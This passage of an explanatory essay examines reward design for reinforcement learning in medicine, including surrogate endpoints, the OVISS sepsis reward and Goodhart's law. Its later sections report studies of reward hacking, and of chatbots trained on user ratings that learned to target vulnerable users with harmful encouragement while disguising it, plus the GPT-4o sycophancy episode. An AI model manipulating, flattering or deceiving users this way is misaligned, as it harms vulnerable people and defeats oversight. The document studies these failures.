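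Few people would defend that as a judgment about health. Health economists also discount future health, but far less. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses 3.5% a year, so an outcome a year away keeps about 97% of its weight. With daily decisions, matching that rate would take a γ of about 0.9999. Engineers avoid factors so close to 1 because Q-learning builds each estimate on the next one, so errors in later estimates would pass back to earlier ones almost undiminished.

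### Dividing the credit among many decisions

Even without discounting, the algorithm has to work out which decisions produced the outcome, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose the only reward is survival at the end of 365 daily decisions, and Q-learning starts with a table of zeros. If it goes through each record from first day to last, the first pass changes only the estimate for the last day. The second pass reaches the day before, and the estimate for the first day doesn't change until the 365th pass.

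Working backwards through each record speeds this up, but small effects still take many patients to detect. Suppose 10% of patients die within a year and a better protocol would cut that to 7%. A trial would need about 1,400 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the benefit comes equally from 30 decisions, each lowers mortality by 0.1 percentage points, and detecting the effect of any one would take about 1.4 million patients per group. Algorithms need fewer patients because they pool similar decisions, but this helps only if those decisions have similar effects.

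*Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship* (2026) gives an example of credit assignment over a long delay. An antibiotic may cure today's patient, but its use breeds resistance, so the drug fails more often in later patients. The study used *abx_amr_simulator* (2026), a software model of prescribing and resistance, and rewarded algorithms only for the results of treating individual patients, with no separate penalty for resistance.

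Algorithms that chose a drug directly for each patient learned effective protocols only in the simplest setting, with a single antibiotic. Algorithms that chose among ready-made prescribing strategies, such as treating only high-risk patients, did well across the range of settings. In the most complex setting, they kept resistance low, while resistance reached its maximum under a fixed rule modelled on ordinary prescribing. Both kinds of algorithm had the same reward, so a long-term goal doesn't always need a surrogate if the learner can connect actions to distant results. But the researchers had written the strategies by hand, which gave the successful algorithms an advantage.

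### Patients whose outcomes are missing

The longer the wait, the more patients leave before anyone can record their outcome. Statisticians call this censoring. It distorts the results if the patients who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose 1,000 patients start a demanding insulin protocol and 1,000 start a simple one.

| Protocol | Stayed | Good outcome among those who stayed | Left | Good outcome among those who left | Good outcome among all |
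|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 700 | 490 (70%) | 300 | 60 (20%) | 55% |
| Simple | 900 | 540 (60%) | 100 | 20 (20%) | 56% |

The clinic sees only the patients who stayed, so the demanding protocol appears to be 10 points better when it is 1 point worse. An analyst can give extra weight to patients who stayed but resembled those who left. This corrects the estimate only if the reasons patients leave can be found in the records.

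How the analyst scores a record that stops early also matters. If the analyst treats the last visit as the end of the patient's course, Q-learning adds no reward after it, so the missing years count as zero. Zero is a harsh score when rewards are positive. But when rewards are penalties, such as −1 for each month of high glucose, zero is the best possible score, so a protocol that drives difficult patients away looks better than one that keeps them.

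Death before the measurement is a different problem, because there is no missing number to recover. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have a kidney function of 30 and the other 80 have 60, for an average of 54. A drug that kills the 20 sickest raises the average among survivors to 60. Designers usually give death its own score, as the Rankin scale does, and then have to decide how much worse death is than other bad outcomes. Counts of ventilator-free days, for example, usually give zero both to a patient who dies and to one who spends the whole period on a ventilator.

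Late outcomes are also hard to use when the protocol keeps changing. If a clinic issues a new version every year and wants to prevent kidney failure within five years, the first patients' full results arrive when the sixth version is due. By then, those patients will have spent four of their five years under later versions, so their outcomes can't be attributed to any single version.

Using outcomes as they arrive creates a further bias, because failures can be confirmed earlier than successes. Suppose success means five years without kidney failure, and 2% of patients on a new drug have kidney failure each year. After one year, 20 of 1,000 patients have had kidney failure and none can yet be counted as a success, so an analyst who counts only settled cases gets a failure rate of 100%. Survival analysis avoids this mistake by counting every patient for as long as the clinic has observed them,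 but it can't supply results for years that no patient has reached.

### What makes a surrogate valid

Using an earlier surrogate as the reward reduces all of these problems. In 1989, Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate can replace the real outcome in a trial if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome. To meet this definition, the surrogate has to predict the outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on it, so that once an analyst knows the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received adds nothing to the prediction.

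A single measurement rarely meets that condition. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. They use an older data set to learn how the early measurements S and the patient's baseline characteristics X predict the late outcome Y, then apply that prediction to patients in a new experiment:

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X], learned from the older data

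E[Y(a)] = E[ E[ μ(S, X) | A = a, X ] ], calculated in the new experiment

Y(a) is the outcome a patient would have under treatment a, and A is the treatment the patient received. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind the method: the experiment compares treatments without confounding, Prentice's condition holds for S and X together, and the relationship between early measurements and late outcomes is the same in both data sets.

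Suppose 10% of past patients whose HbA1c was on target at six months had a serious complication within five years, compared with 20% of the others. A new drug raises the share of patients on target from 40% to 70%. A surrogate index based on these rates predicts that complications will fall from 16% to 13%. But if the drug also damages the heart and this adds 4 percentage points to the complication rate, complications actually rise to 17%.

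The prediction can fail even if the drug has no side effects. Patients who reach their target may also exercise more and take all their medicines reliably. If those habits explain the whole gap between 10% and 20%, lowering HbA1c with a drug will prevent nothing. The problem here is an unrecorded factor that affects both the surrogate and the outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* is mainly about this problem and proposes a version of the method designed to allow for it.

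The index has worked in some settings outside medicine. In a job-training experiment in California, Athey and colleagues could have estimated the effect on employment over nine years from the first six quarters, with a standard error 35% smaller. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used the index to decide which customers should receive an offer. After the first month, the index's estimates of the offer's average effect were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. A targeting rule based directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably outperform the status quo. Short-term results were therefore useful for predicting the long-term outcome but poor as goals. Neither study involved drugs, which can harm a patient in ways that the early measurements miss.

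A reward also has to meet a stricter standard than a trial's surrogate. A trial compares two treatments, so Prentice's condition has to hold only for that comparison. The Singapore diabetes protocol chose among 13 actions, so its reward would have to be a fair guide to each of them in every kind of patient. If one drug lowers HbA1c in a way that does patients no good, the algorithm will still favour it, an example of Goodhart's law. Waiting for the real outcome doesn't solve everything either, since the one-year results in Rhee's stroke study had the same apparent confounding as the three-month ones.

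### Two trials in which the surrogate improved and deaths rose

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the beats saves lives. The researchers first gave patients the drugs openly, then randomised only those whose extra beats had largely disappeared to either the drug that had worked or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%) (Echt et al., *New England Journal of Medicine*, 1991).

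The drugs had already suppressed extra heartbeats in every patient in the comparison, so a reward based on suppression would have given them a nearly perfect score. Yet 43 patients on the drugs died of arrhythmia, compared with 16 on placebo. The drugs apparently suppressed frequent minor disturbances while provoking rare fatal ones. An algorithm rewarded for suppression would not have learned this from the records available before the trial, because its reward didn't include deaths.

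The ACCORD trial tested HbA1c, a surrogate that many diabetes protocols use as a reward. It randomised 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to an intensive HbA1c target below 6.0% or a standard target between 7.0% and 7.9%. The groups reached median levels of 6.4% and 7.5%. In 2008 the researchers stopped the intensive treatment early, after an average of 3.5 years. By then 257 of 5,128 patients in the intensive group had died (5.0%), compared with 203 of 5,123 in the standard group (4.0%). The hazard ratio for death was 1.22 (95% interval 1.01 to 1.46). The main outcome, which combined heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, was slightly less common in the intensive group, but the difference could have been due to chance.

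Under the Singapore reward, the intensive group might have scored almost 20 points more per patient than the standard group, despite having more deaths. Reviews every four months would give about ten over 3.5 years. A typical patient in the intensive group would have had an HbA1c below 7% each time and earned +10, while a typical patient in the standard group would have earned −10. The score of +4 or −4 at the last visit changes little, since one extra death per 100 patients lowers the average by only 0.08 points. About 7 more patients per 100 in the intensive group had hypoglycaemia that needed medical help, which would subtract another 0.14 points if each had one episode.

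The Singapore protocol aimed for an HbA1c of 7%, not 6%, and did not copy ACCORD's treatment. Another trial, ADVANCE, lowered HbA1c to 6.5% in a similar population and found no increase in deaths. ACCORD and ADVANCE reached nearly the same glucose level with different drugs and at different speeds, so how patients reach a target can matter as much as the target itself. A reward based on HbA1c alone can't distinguish between different ways of reaching the same level.

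In a later analysis of ACCORD, published in *Diabetes Care* in 2010, Riddle and colleagues reported that patients with a lower average HbA1c during the trial were less likely to die, including those in the intensive group. An algorithm trained on these patients' records would associate low glucose with survival and could recommend more intensive treatment, even though the randomised comparison showed that intensive treatment raised mortality. Patients whose glucose stayed high despite intensive treatment may have been sicker or may have received more and more drugs without benefit.

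### The OVISS reward

Sepsis outcomes arrive soon enough that a designer could reward survival alone, but OVISS, a study of when to start vasopressin in septic shock, also rewarded surrogates. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the article reporting the study, used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals who were already receiving norepinephrine. The algorithm was trained on 3,608 of them to choose every hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin. The article describes the reward as a weighted combination of hospital mortality and four measurements. The weights are listed in *OVISS*, an appraisal on The Bottom Line, a website that reviews intensive care research.

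| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death, applied to the last recorded hour | −20 |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Lower blood lactate over the next six hours | +1 |
| Mean arterial pressure back to at least 65 within four hours | +1 |
| Lower SOFA score (a measure of organ failure) over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lower norepinephrine dose over the next four hours | +1 |

The discount factor was 0.99 per hour, so a death at hour 120, measured from the first hour, subtracts only 20 × 0.99¹²⁰, or about 6 points. If the norepinephrine dose falls in each of the first seven hours, the reward is about 6.8 points, which more than offsets the penalty for that death.

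The time windows may allow a single improvement to earn points several times. Suppose the dose falls once, between hours 10 and 11, and stays down. If the formula compares the current dose with the dose four hours later, it finds a reduction at hours 7, 8, 9 and 10 and awards 4 points. Likewise, one lasting fall in the SOFA score earns 3 points in each of six hours, for a total of 18. The standard SOFA score includes the norepinephrine dose and changes by a point when the dose crosses 0.1 µg/kg/min. One dose reduction across that threshold could therefore earn 22 points, more than the penalty for death, without any change in the patient's organs. The Bottom Line makes this objection more generally, arguing that rewards that look ahead count some benefits twice because Q-learning already accounts for future hours.

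This matters especially for vasopressin because it also raises blood pressure, so doctors can give less norepinephrine. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that two large trials, VASST and VANISH, confirmed that effect but found no reduction in overall mortality. Among the less severely ill of VASST's 778 patients, vasopressin was associated with lower mortality at 90 days (35.8% against 46.1%). Kalimouttou and colleagues cite this subgroup in support of earlier treatment, but note that the test for a difference between subgroups gave p = 0.10. A fall in the norepinephrine dose is therefore weak evidence that vasopressin has helped the patient, even though it increases the reward.

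The points for each hour survived cause a different problem, because the records end when a patient recovers from shock, leaves intensive care or reaches 120 hours. The Bottom Line calculates that a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours gets the same score as one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours, since 44 − 20 = 24. With discounting, the patient who died scores slightly higher, 22.8 points to 21.4. These figures leave out the other rewards, and nobody has shown how much the hourly points affected the learned protocol. They could even have discouraged vasopressin by making quick recovery less valuable.

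In the three outside data sets, the protocol would have started vasopressin in more patients than the doctors did (87% versus 31%) and at a lower norepinephrine dose. Patients whose care matched the protocol in a given hour had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an odds ratio of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). This figure comes from recorded deaths, so it doesn't depend directly on the reward's weights. But it compares patients whose doctors made different choices, so it may be confounded.

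Kalimouttou and colleagues also report that the protocol scored better than the doctors on each part of the reward separately, including mortality. This is only limited evidence that surrogates didn't produce the whole gain, because the separate advantages add up to 149 while the overall advantage is 31. The parts must therefore be on different scales, so we can't use them to work out how much each contributed.

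The sensitivity analyses are less favourable. With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and its interval (0.79 to 1.11) included 1, the value for no effect. At that factor, a death 24 hours away counts for less than 6 points. The result also lost statistical significance with two-hour steps or with different reward weights.

How much the last finding matters depends on what the researchers changed. The article describes a version that gave every part of the reward the same weight. Murray and colleagues take this to include death, which would make the test harsh and not very informative, since few clinicians would want a protocol that gives a death the same weight as a change in lactate. The Bottom Line describes equal weights for everything except death. In that case, the main change was to cut the SOFA reward from 3 points to 1, and the result is fragile because it disappeared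 after such a small change.

Murray and colleagues suggest a more useful test, in which the surrogate rewards together can never exceed the penalty for death. They also recommend factors of 0.5 to 0.7 to separate immediate effects from long-term ones. They object to the study's three simple comparison rules because all of them start vasopressin late. One, for example, starts it at a norepinephrine dose above 0.7 µg/kg/min, when guidelines suggest 0.25 to 0.5. A rule that started the drug early might have done as well as the algorithm. Kalimouttou and colleagues did test one such rule as a check for confounding, and starting everyone after two hours showed no association with mortality (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30).

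In trials of vasopressin and related drugs, the relative risk of death was 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04), so Murray and colleagues regard OVISS's result as larger than expected. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a randomised trial of timing that could help. Hospitals would start the drug when the norepinephrine-equivalent dose reaches either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min. This would test early treatment in general, but not the learned protocol's choice of patients.

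### Hospital visits and spending as measures of health

Health systems record bills and admissions, so the use of care is a convenient surrogate for illness. But people also use less care when they can't get it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that selected patients for extra help with complex conditions. The software predicted each patient's future costs and did not use reinforcement learning.

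The algorithm predicted cost accurately for both Black and White patients, and the bias came from using cost as the target. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so Black patients received lower risk scores for the same level of illness. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Selecting patients by illness would have raised the share of qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%.

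The same risk arises when reinforcement learning is used to choose treatments. Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, studied 3,175 people in Virginia and Washington covered by Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The researchers work for Waymark, a care management company. Their algorithm chose among nine actions, including help with housing, food, transport, mental health and substance use. The reward subtracted points for emergency visits and hospital stays, and added points for a falling risk score and for actions that matched the patient's main area of risk.

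The researchers estimated that the protocol would reduce the share of patients with an emergency visit or hospital stay from 58% to 46% (a difference of 12 percentage points, 95% interval 2.2 to 21.8). They got this estimate by simulating the care of 318 test patients with a model learned from the same programme. The protocol's recommendations differed sharply from those of the staff.

| Recommended action | Staff | Learned protocol |
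|---|---|---|
| Chronic condition management | 36% | 54% |
| Substance use support | below 0.1% | 26% |
| Mental health support | 34% | 4% |
| Housing assistance | 10% | 3% |
| Food assistance | 9% | 1% |

Basu and colleagues deny that the algorithm devalued mental health care. They reviewed patient charts and found that it often identified substance use behind symptoms of anxiety or depression when staff had treated only those symptoms. That is plausible, since 20% of the patients had a substance use disorder. But staff had almost never chosen substance use support, so the records contain hardly any evidence of its effect, and the estimated benefit relies on the model's extrapolation. Basu and colleagues also credit the algorithm with connecting poor housing to lung disease, although across all patients it recommended housing help less than a third as often as staff did.

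The reward could also explain the change. Food, housing and relief from depression matter to people even if they don't prevent a hospital visit, but a reward based on visits doesn't include that benefit. Transport assistance could even lower the protocol's reward if it allowed a sick patient to reach an emergency department. The study cannot distinguish these explanations because its main outcome was the same use of care that the reward was meant to reduce.

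Its fairness test has a similar limit. The researchers report that a measure of disparity between racial and ethnic groups fell from 8.9% to 5.6%, but they calculated it from acute care events. If members of one group avoid hospitals because of cost or distance, they will appear healthier than they are, and the test won't detect the error.

### The case for frequent rewards

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* that intermediate rewards make protocols safer, because an algorithm that learns only from a distant outcome can exploit any accident in the data that predicts it. They regard frequent rewards tied to the mechanism of disease as the main defence. They argue that chronic disease suits this approach because clinics make dozens to hundreds of decisions per patient each year and regularly measure blood pressure, HbA1c and kidney function.

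Their framework, developed at a company called Altitude, rewards a protocol for bringing the patient's condition under control quickly, with smaller rewards for progress along the way. It can also deduct a little for each week without progress. For most patients with diabetes, control means an HbA1c below 7.0% on treatment, with a looser target for those who are frail or prone to hypoglycaemia. The reward tiers follow ACCESS, a model under which the US Medicare and Medicaid agency pays for chronic care according to such targets.

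Singh and colleagues are right that clinics will learn much faster from a monthly blood pressure reading than from a stroke every ten years, and trials of several classes of drug have linked lower blood pressure to fewer strokes. But they also claim that the payment model gives their weights external validity. Even if a contract shows that a payer values a target, evidence from patients is still needed to show that reaching it by a particular route keeps them healthier. In ACCORD, intensive treatment lowered patients' blood sugar, but more of them died than under standard treatment.

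In the framework's simulation of patients with diabetes, a protocol that gave more weight to the records of more capable clinicians did 15 percentage points better on the time-to-control measure than both the clinicians and a protocol that weighted all records equally. The simulation scored success by glucose control, so it couldn't show whether a protocol that achieved control also caused more deaths.

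Frequent measurement can also make patients seem to improve when they haven't. Singh and colleagues want the algorithm to be able to schedule tests, because more readings give better information. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is too high on average but varies enough that one reading in five meets the target. The chance that at least one reading meets it is 59% with four readings a year and 93% with 12. A clinic that counted the first such reading as control could improve its results by ordering more tests. Requiring several on-target readings in a row would largely prevent this.

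Some early rewards avoid the problem because they measure something that matters in itself. An episode of hypoglycaemia, for example, is bad for the patient whether or not it predicts a later outcome. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) takes this approach in simulated tasks such as renewing a prescription. The agent receives a small penalty for each piece of information it requests before it commits to an action, because needless questions delay care. The designer doesn't have to prove that such penalties predict a later outcome, but still has to weigh them against it.

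### Choosing the weights

A phase I cancer trial illustrates that choice. It looks for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. Escalating doses more aggressively finds that dose more reliably but causes toxic effects in more participants. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) trained an algorithm to assign doses in simulated trials, with and without a penalty for serious toxic effects.

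| Result | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that chose the correct dose | 56% | 60–61% |
| Serious toxic effects per trial | 6.5 | 9.1–9.8 |
| Unsafe-patient fraction | 18% | 32–36% |
| Trials stopped by mistake | 3.5% | 0.4–0.8% |

Removing a penalty with a weight of only 0.05 raised accuracy by about 4 points and toxic effects by about 40% or more. Neither version malfunctioned, because the weight determined how much harm patients in the trial would bear to improve the dose for later patients. A researcher who reported only accuracy would have preferred the more dangerous version.

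A heavier penalty for resistance isn't always safer. The antibiotic simulator has a setting, λ, that shifts the reward from individual patients' outcomes towards low resistance in the community. The stewardship study kept it at 0. At the other extreme, patients' recovery would no longer count, and the highest-scoring protocol would withhold antibiotics from everyone. Between the two, raising λ also gives more weight to an outdated measurement, because the penalty depends on recorded resistance, which hospitals often update only once a year.

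*medR* (2026), which proposes an automated way to design rewards, notes that small changes in weights can greatly alter a clinical protocol. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should make sensitivity to the reward a main analysis, not a minor check. If a small change produces a very different protocol, the specification is flawed, and researchers shouldn't simply pick the version that scores best. By that standard, the loss of significance under different weights should be one of OVISS's main findings.

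The same review advises against using a large penalty to rule out a treatment that a patient must never receive, because enough smaller rewards can outweigh any finite penalty, even OVISS's 20 points for death. A designer can instead remove the treatment from the algorithm's list of actions, as Basu and colleagues did for interventions that violated clinical constraints. This works for a drug that a patient is allergic to, but not for death, which is an outcome rather than an action.

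## What happens when a system is rewarded for measured wellbeing?

Many patients seek care because they are in pain, exhausted or depressed, and no blood test shows how they feel. A clinic that wants a protocol to improve wellbeing has to measure it with questionnaires, ratings, phone sensors or records of app use. Researchers call patients' own reports about their health patient-reported outcomes. As a reward, such a score has the weaknesses of any surrogate and an additional one, because the protocol can influence whether, when and how patients answer.

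### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind this collapse and notes that they often occur together.

The regressional mechanism needs only random error. If a score M is true wellbeing G plus unrelated noise, and both follow a bell curve, then

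E[G | M] = average + (variance of G ÷ variance of M) × (M − average)

Suppose a clinic tries many protocols, and true wellbeing accounts for 60% of the variance in their scores. A protocol chosen because it scored 10 points above average will, on average, deliver a true benefit of 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. The other 4 points are luck, because the highest scores tend to be the ones that luck raised. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because an analyst can use Bayes' rule to shrink each score toward the average. Shrinking can change which protocol is chosen. If a rival scored 12 points above average in a small pilot where only 30% of the variance was real, its expected benefit is 3.6 points, less than the first protocol's 6.

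This mild result depends on the bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors have a much thicker tail than true wellbeing, score and wellbeing can be negatively correlated among the top scorers. In a less extreme example, an app team tests 1,000 versions of a message whose true effects lie between −5 and +5 points. In ten versions, a fault preselects "very good" on the rating screen, which adds 30 points to the score. Those ten take the top ten places, but their average true effect is no better than that of a version picked at random.

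In the extremal mechanism, optimisation pushes patients outside the range where the score was a good guide to wellbeing. After surgery, patients whose pain falls from 7 to 3 out of 10 usually breathe more deeply and walk sooner. Getting everyone from 3 to 0 may take opioid doses that leave some patients barely awake.

The causal mechanism applies when the score is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. People who fill in a mood diary every day may do so because recovery has given them the energy. An app that pressures everyone to make daily entries will get more entries without improving recovery. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from chatbots. If informative answers tend to be long, a system rewarded for length produces longer answers that are no more informative.

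The adversarial mechanism requires someone with a different goal. If a ward's bonus depends on a satisfaction survey, staff may give the form only to cheerful patients. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The designer of a learning algorithm likewise gives it an incentive to raise its score in any way it can, although the algorithm doesn't resent its target as staff might.

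### How scores rise when patients don't improve

The simplest way to raise measured wellbeing without improving it is to choose when to ask. Suppose a user's mood is 70 in the hours after a walk and 50 otherwise, and those hours make up a quarter of waking time. Questions at random times give an average of 55. If the app asks only after walks, the average rises to 70, though the user feels the same as before. A protocol that controls its own reminders could learn to do this without anyone intending it.

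A system can also learn to provide relief that wears off. Suppose an app reassures a person with health anxiety, which lifts their mood by 10 points for an hour but lowers it by 1 point in each of the next 23 hours, because they check their symptoms more often. A rating at the end of the chat records +10, but the effect over the whole day is 10 − 23, or −13 point-hours. A bandit algorithm like the one in PEARL, which ignores later effects, would choose reassurance every time. It could also make the opposite error and avoid therapies that make people face what they fear, since these often feel worse at first.

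Patients can also change the standard they use to judge their own health. In 1999 Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz described this as response shift, and distinguished changes in a patient's internal standards, in what the patient values, and in what the patient takes a word like "health" to mean. Suppose a woman with arthritis rates her health at 50, and six months later, with the same pain and stiffness, rates it at 60. Researchers sometimes ask patients to rate their earlier state again by their current standard. If she now rates her earlier state at 60, the 10-point gain came from her changed standard. If another patient gives 50 both times but now rates the earlier state at 35, comparing the two original ratings hides a 15-point improvement. This method relies on memory, which introduces other errors.

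It is hard to say whether response shift is an error. Some treatments for chronic pain aim at acceptance, and a patient who has accepted an illness may really be better off. But a patient who has stopped hoping for treatment can report the same wellbeing score, and rewarding a protocol for that score would reinforce both changes equally.

Drop-out can raise an average score even when no patient's wellbeing changes, just as it made the demanding insulin protocol look better than it was. Suppose 100 patients average 60, and the 20 who are worst off, at 30 each, stop answering. The other 80 now average (6,000 − 600) ÷ 80 = 67.5, so a protocol that irritates depressed patients until they delete the app would be rewarded for a 7.5-point gain.

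The clinic can limit the damage by reporting a range instead of a single average. On a scale from 0 to 100, the true average after the drop-out could be anywhere from 54 to 74, depending on how the patients who stopped answering are doing. Filling each gap with the patient's last answer gives 60, which assumes those patients haven't changed. Counting each missing answer as 0 means the system no longer gains by losing patients, but it rewards the system for pestering them. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* points out that repeated messages can become a burden and that a missing response may mean disengagement, so it shouldn't count as a neutral result.

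### Two experiments with simulated insulin

The best-controlled evidence on gaming of rewards comes from simulators, where researchers can compute both the reward and the true goal. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used an extended version of the type 1 diabetes simulator from Frost and colleagues' work on timing. Every five minutes, the algorithm chose an insulin dose based on the last four hours of glucose readings and doses. Its reward was a medical measure of glycaemic risk. The researchers defined the true goal as minimising the patient's expected cost, at $1,350 for each emergency visit for hypoglycaemia and $0.32 for each unit of insulin.

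Larger neural networks reduced the risk further, but they used so much more insulin that their treatment cost more overall. At those prices, they must have used more than about 4,200 extra units for each emergency visit avoided. Many doctors would accept the extra cost and consider the result a success. Pan and colleagues chose the viewpoint of a patient who can't afford the insulin, so their experiment shows a conflict between two reasonable goals as much as a malfunction.

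Researchers tested nine imperfect rewards in four simulated settings, including traffic and a pandemic. Five led to worse results on the true goal, and in four of those the behaviour changed abruptly as the networks grew. The score and the true goal were strongly positively correlated in most cases, but the systems still gamed the score. A wellbeing score may therefore fail as a reward even if a validation study finds that it correlates well with actual wellbeing.

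Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned this observation into a definition. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true goal under some base policy, such as current care. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy achieves less of the true goal than the base policy does. In their insulin task, roughly the reverse of Pan and colleagues', the true goal is the patient's health and the proxy puts more weight on saving money on insulin. The table gives median health scores, in thousands, where closer to zero is better.

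| Protocol | Health score |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, with doses kept close to the base policy's | −74.8 |
| Trained on the proxy, with glucose levels and doses both kept close | −47.6 |
| Trained directly on health | −43.4 |

Optimising the proxy alone made the score eight times worse. Keeping each dose similar to the base policy's prevented this but brought no improvement, because a slightly low dose every five minutes eventually moves glucose far outside the healthy range. The successful version also penalised the algorithm for putting patients in states that were rare under the base policy.

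### Chatbots trained on user ratings

A system that talks with its users can influence the people who rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a model that its developer had already trained to be safe, had it talk to simulated users, retrained it on each user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and repeated the cycle.

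In their therapy setting, a user tells a chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use, violence or theft, and a second language model simulates how that user would rate the reply. At first, every simulated user rewarded encouragement. Within a few rounds, the chatbot stopped mentioning the dangers and began urging users to give in, sometimes with practical advice.

Williams and colleagues concede that real therapy users wouldn't all behave this way, and that many would value a hard truth. They therefore made only a small share of users open to this kind of influence, and the conversation's background described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were open to it, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sound advice. The effect remained when the background didn't call them gullible.

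The harm done by such a system would barely show in averages. If 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Its written reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing, so reading it didn't help reveal the problem either.

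The people in the experiment were simulated and another language model supplied the ratings, so the experiment can't show how many real patients would reward bad advice, or how strongly. It does show that optimisation can lead a model to give bad advice even when only a few people reward it, and that ordinary sampling was enough to find those people. The researchers also tried optimising over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce more harm than optimising over one or two steps did.

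A real case followed six months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which together with other changes weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because the users had responded well. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

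OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI called this an early assessment and had changed several things at once, including the use of memory, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings. For a clinic, the more useful lesson comes from the trial before release, which measured whether users liked the product. The new reward already measured nearly the same thing, so the trial's good result added little information.

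### Engagement, attachment and wellbeing

App companies often measure success by how much people use the product. Usage is somewhat informative because bored or irritated patients leave, but patients who have recovered may leave too. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued conversation even when less would serve the person better.

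A randomised trial shows what such a reward would favour. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) built five versions of one language model, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Each of 2,028 British adults was assigned one version, talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and rated it from 0 to 100 after each conversation.

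In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the versions that avoided a relationship, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points. Ratings of helpfulness didn't differ detectably at any stage. Sadness at the end of conversations, which the researchers used as a sign of attachment, was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it grew over the month. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health.

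A developer who tuned warmth on first-day ratings would therefore choose a model whose appeal fades while users' attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues did not train their models on ratings, so the trial shows the direction in which ratings would push a model, but not how far. Appeal peaked at moderate warmth, which suggests that ratings would at least discourage the most cloying behaviour. A month of short, assigned conversations may also differ from years of use by people who sought out a companion.

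Studies of people who chose to use companion chatbots are confounded in the same way as hospital records. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and found that heavier use at the start predicted continued heavy use, which in turn predicted slightly lower wellbeing later. These indirect associations were only −0.02 to −0.03, and the direct ones were not significant. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) also found lower wellbeing among people who used chatbots for companionship, especially heavy users, but people who already feel low may be more likely to turn to chatbots.

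### Mental health systems in 2026

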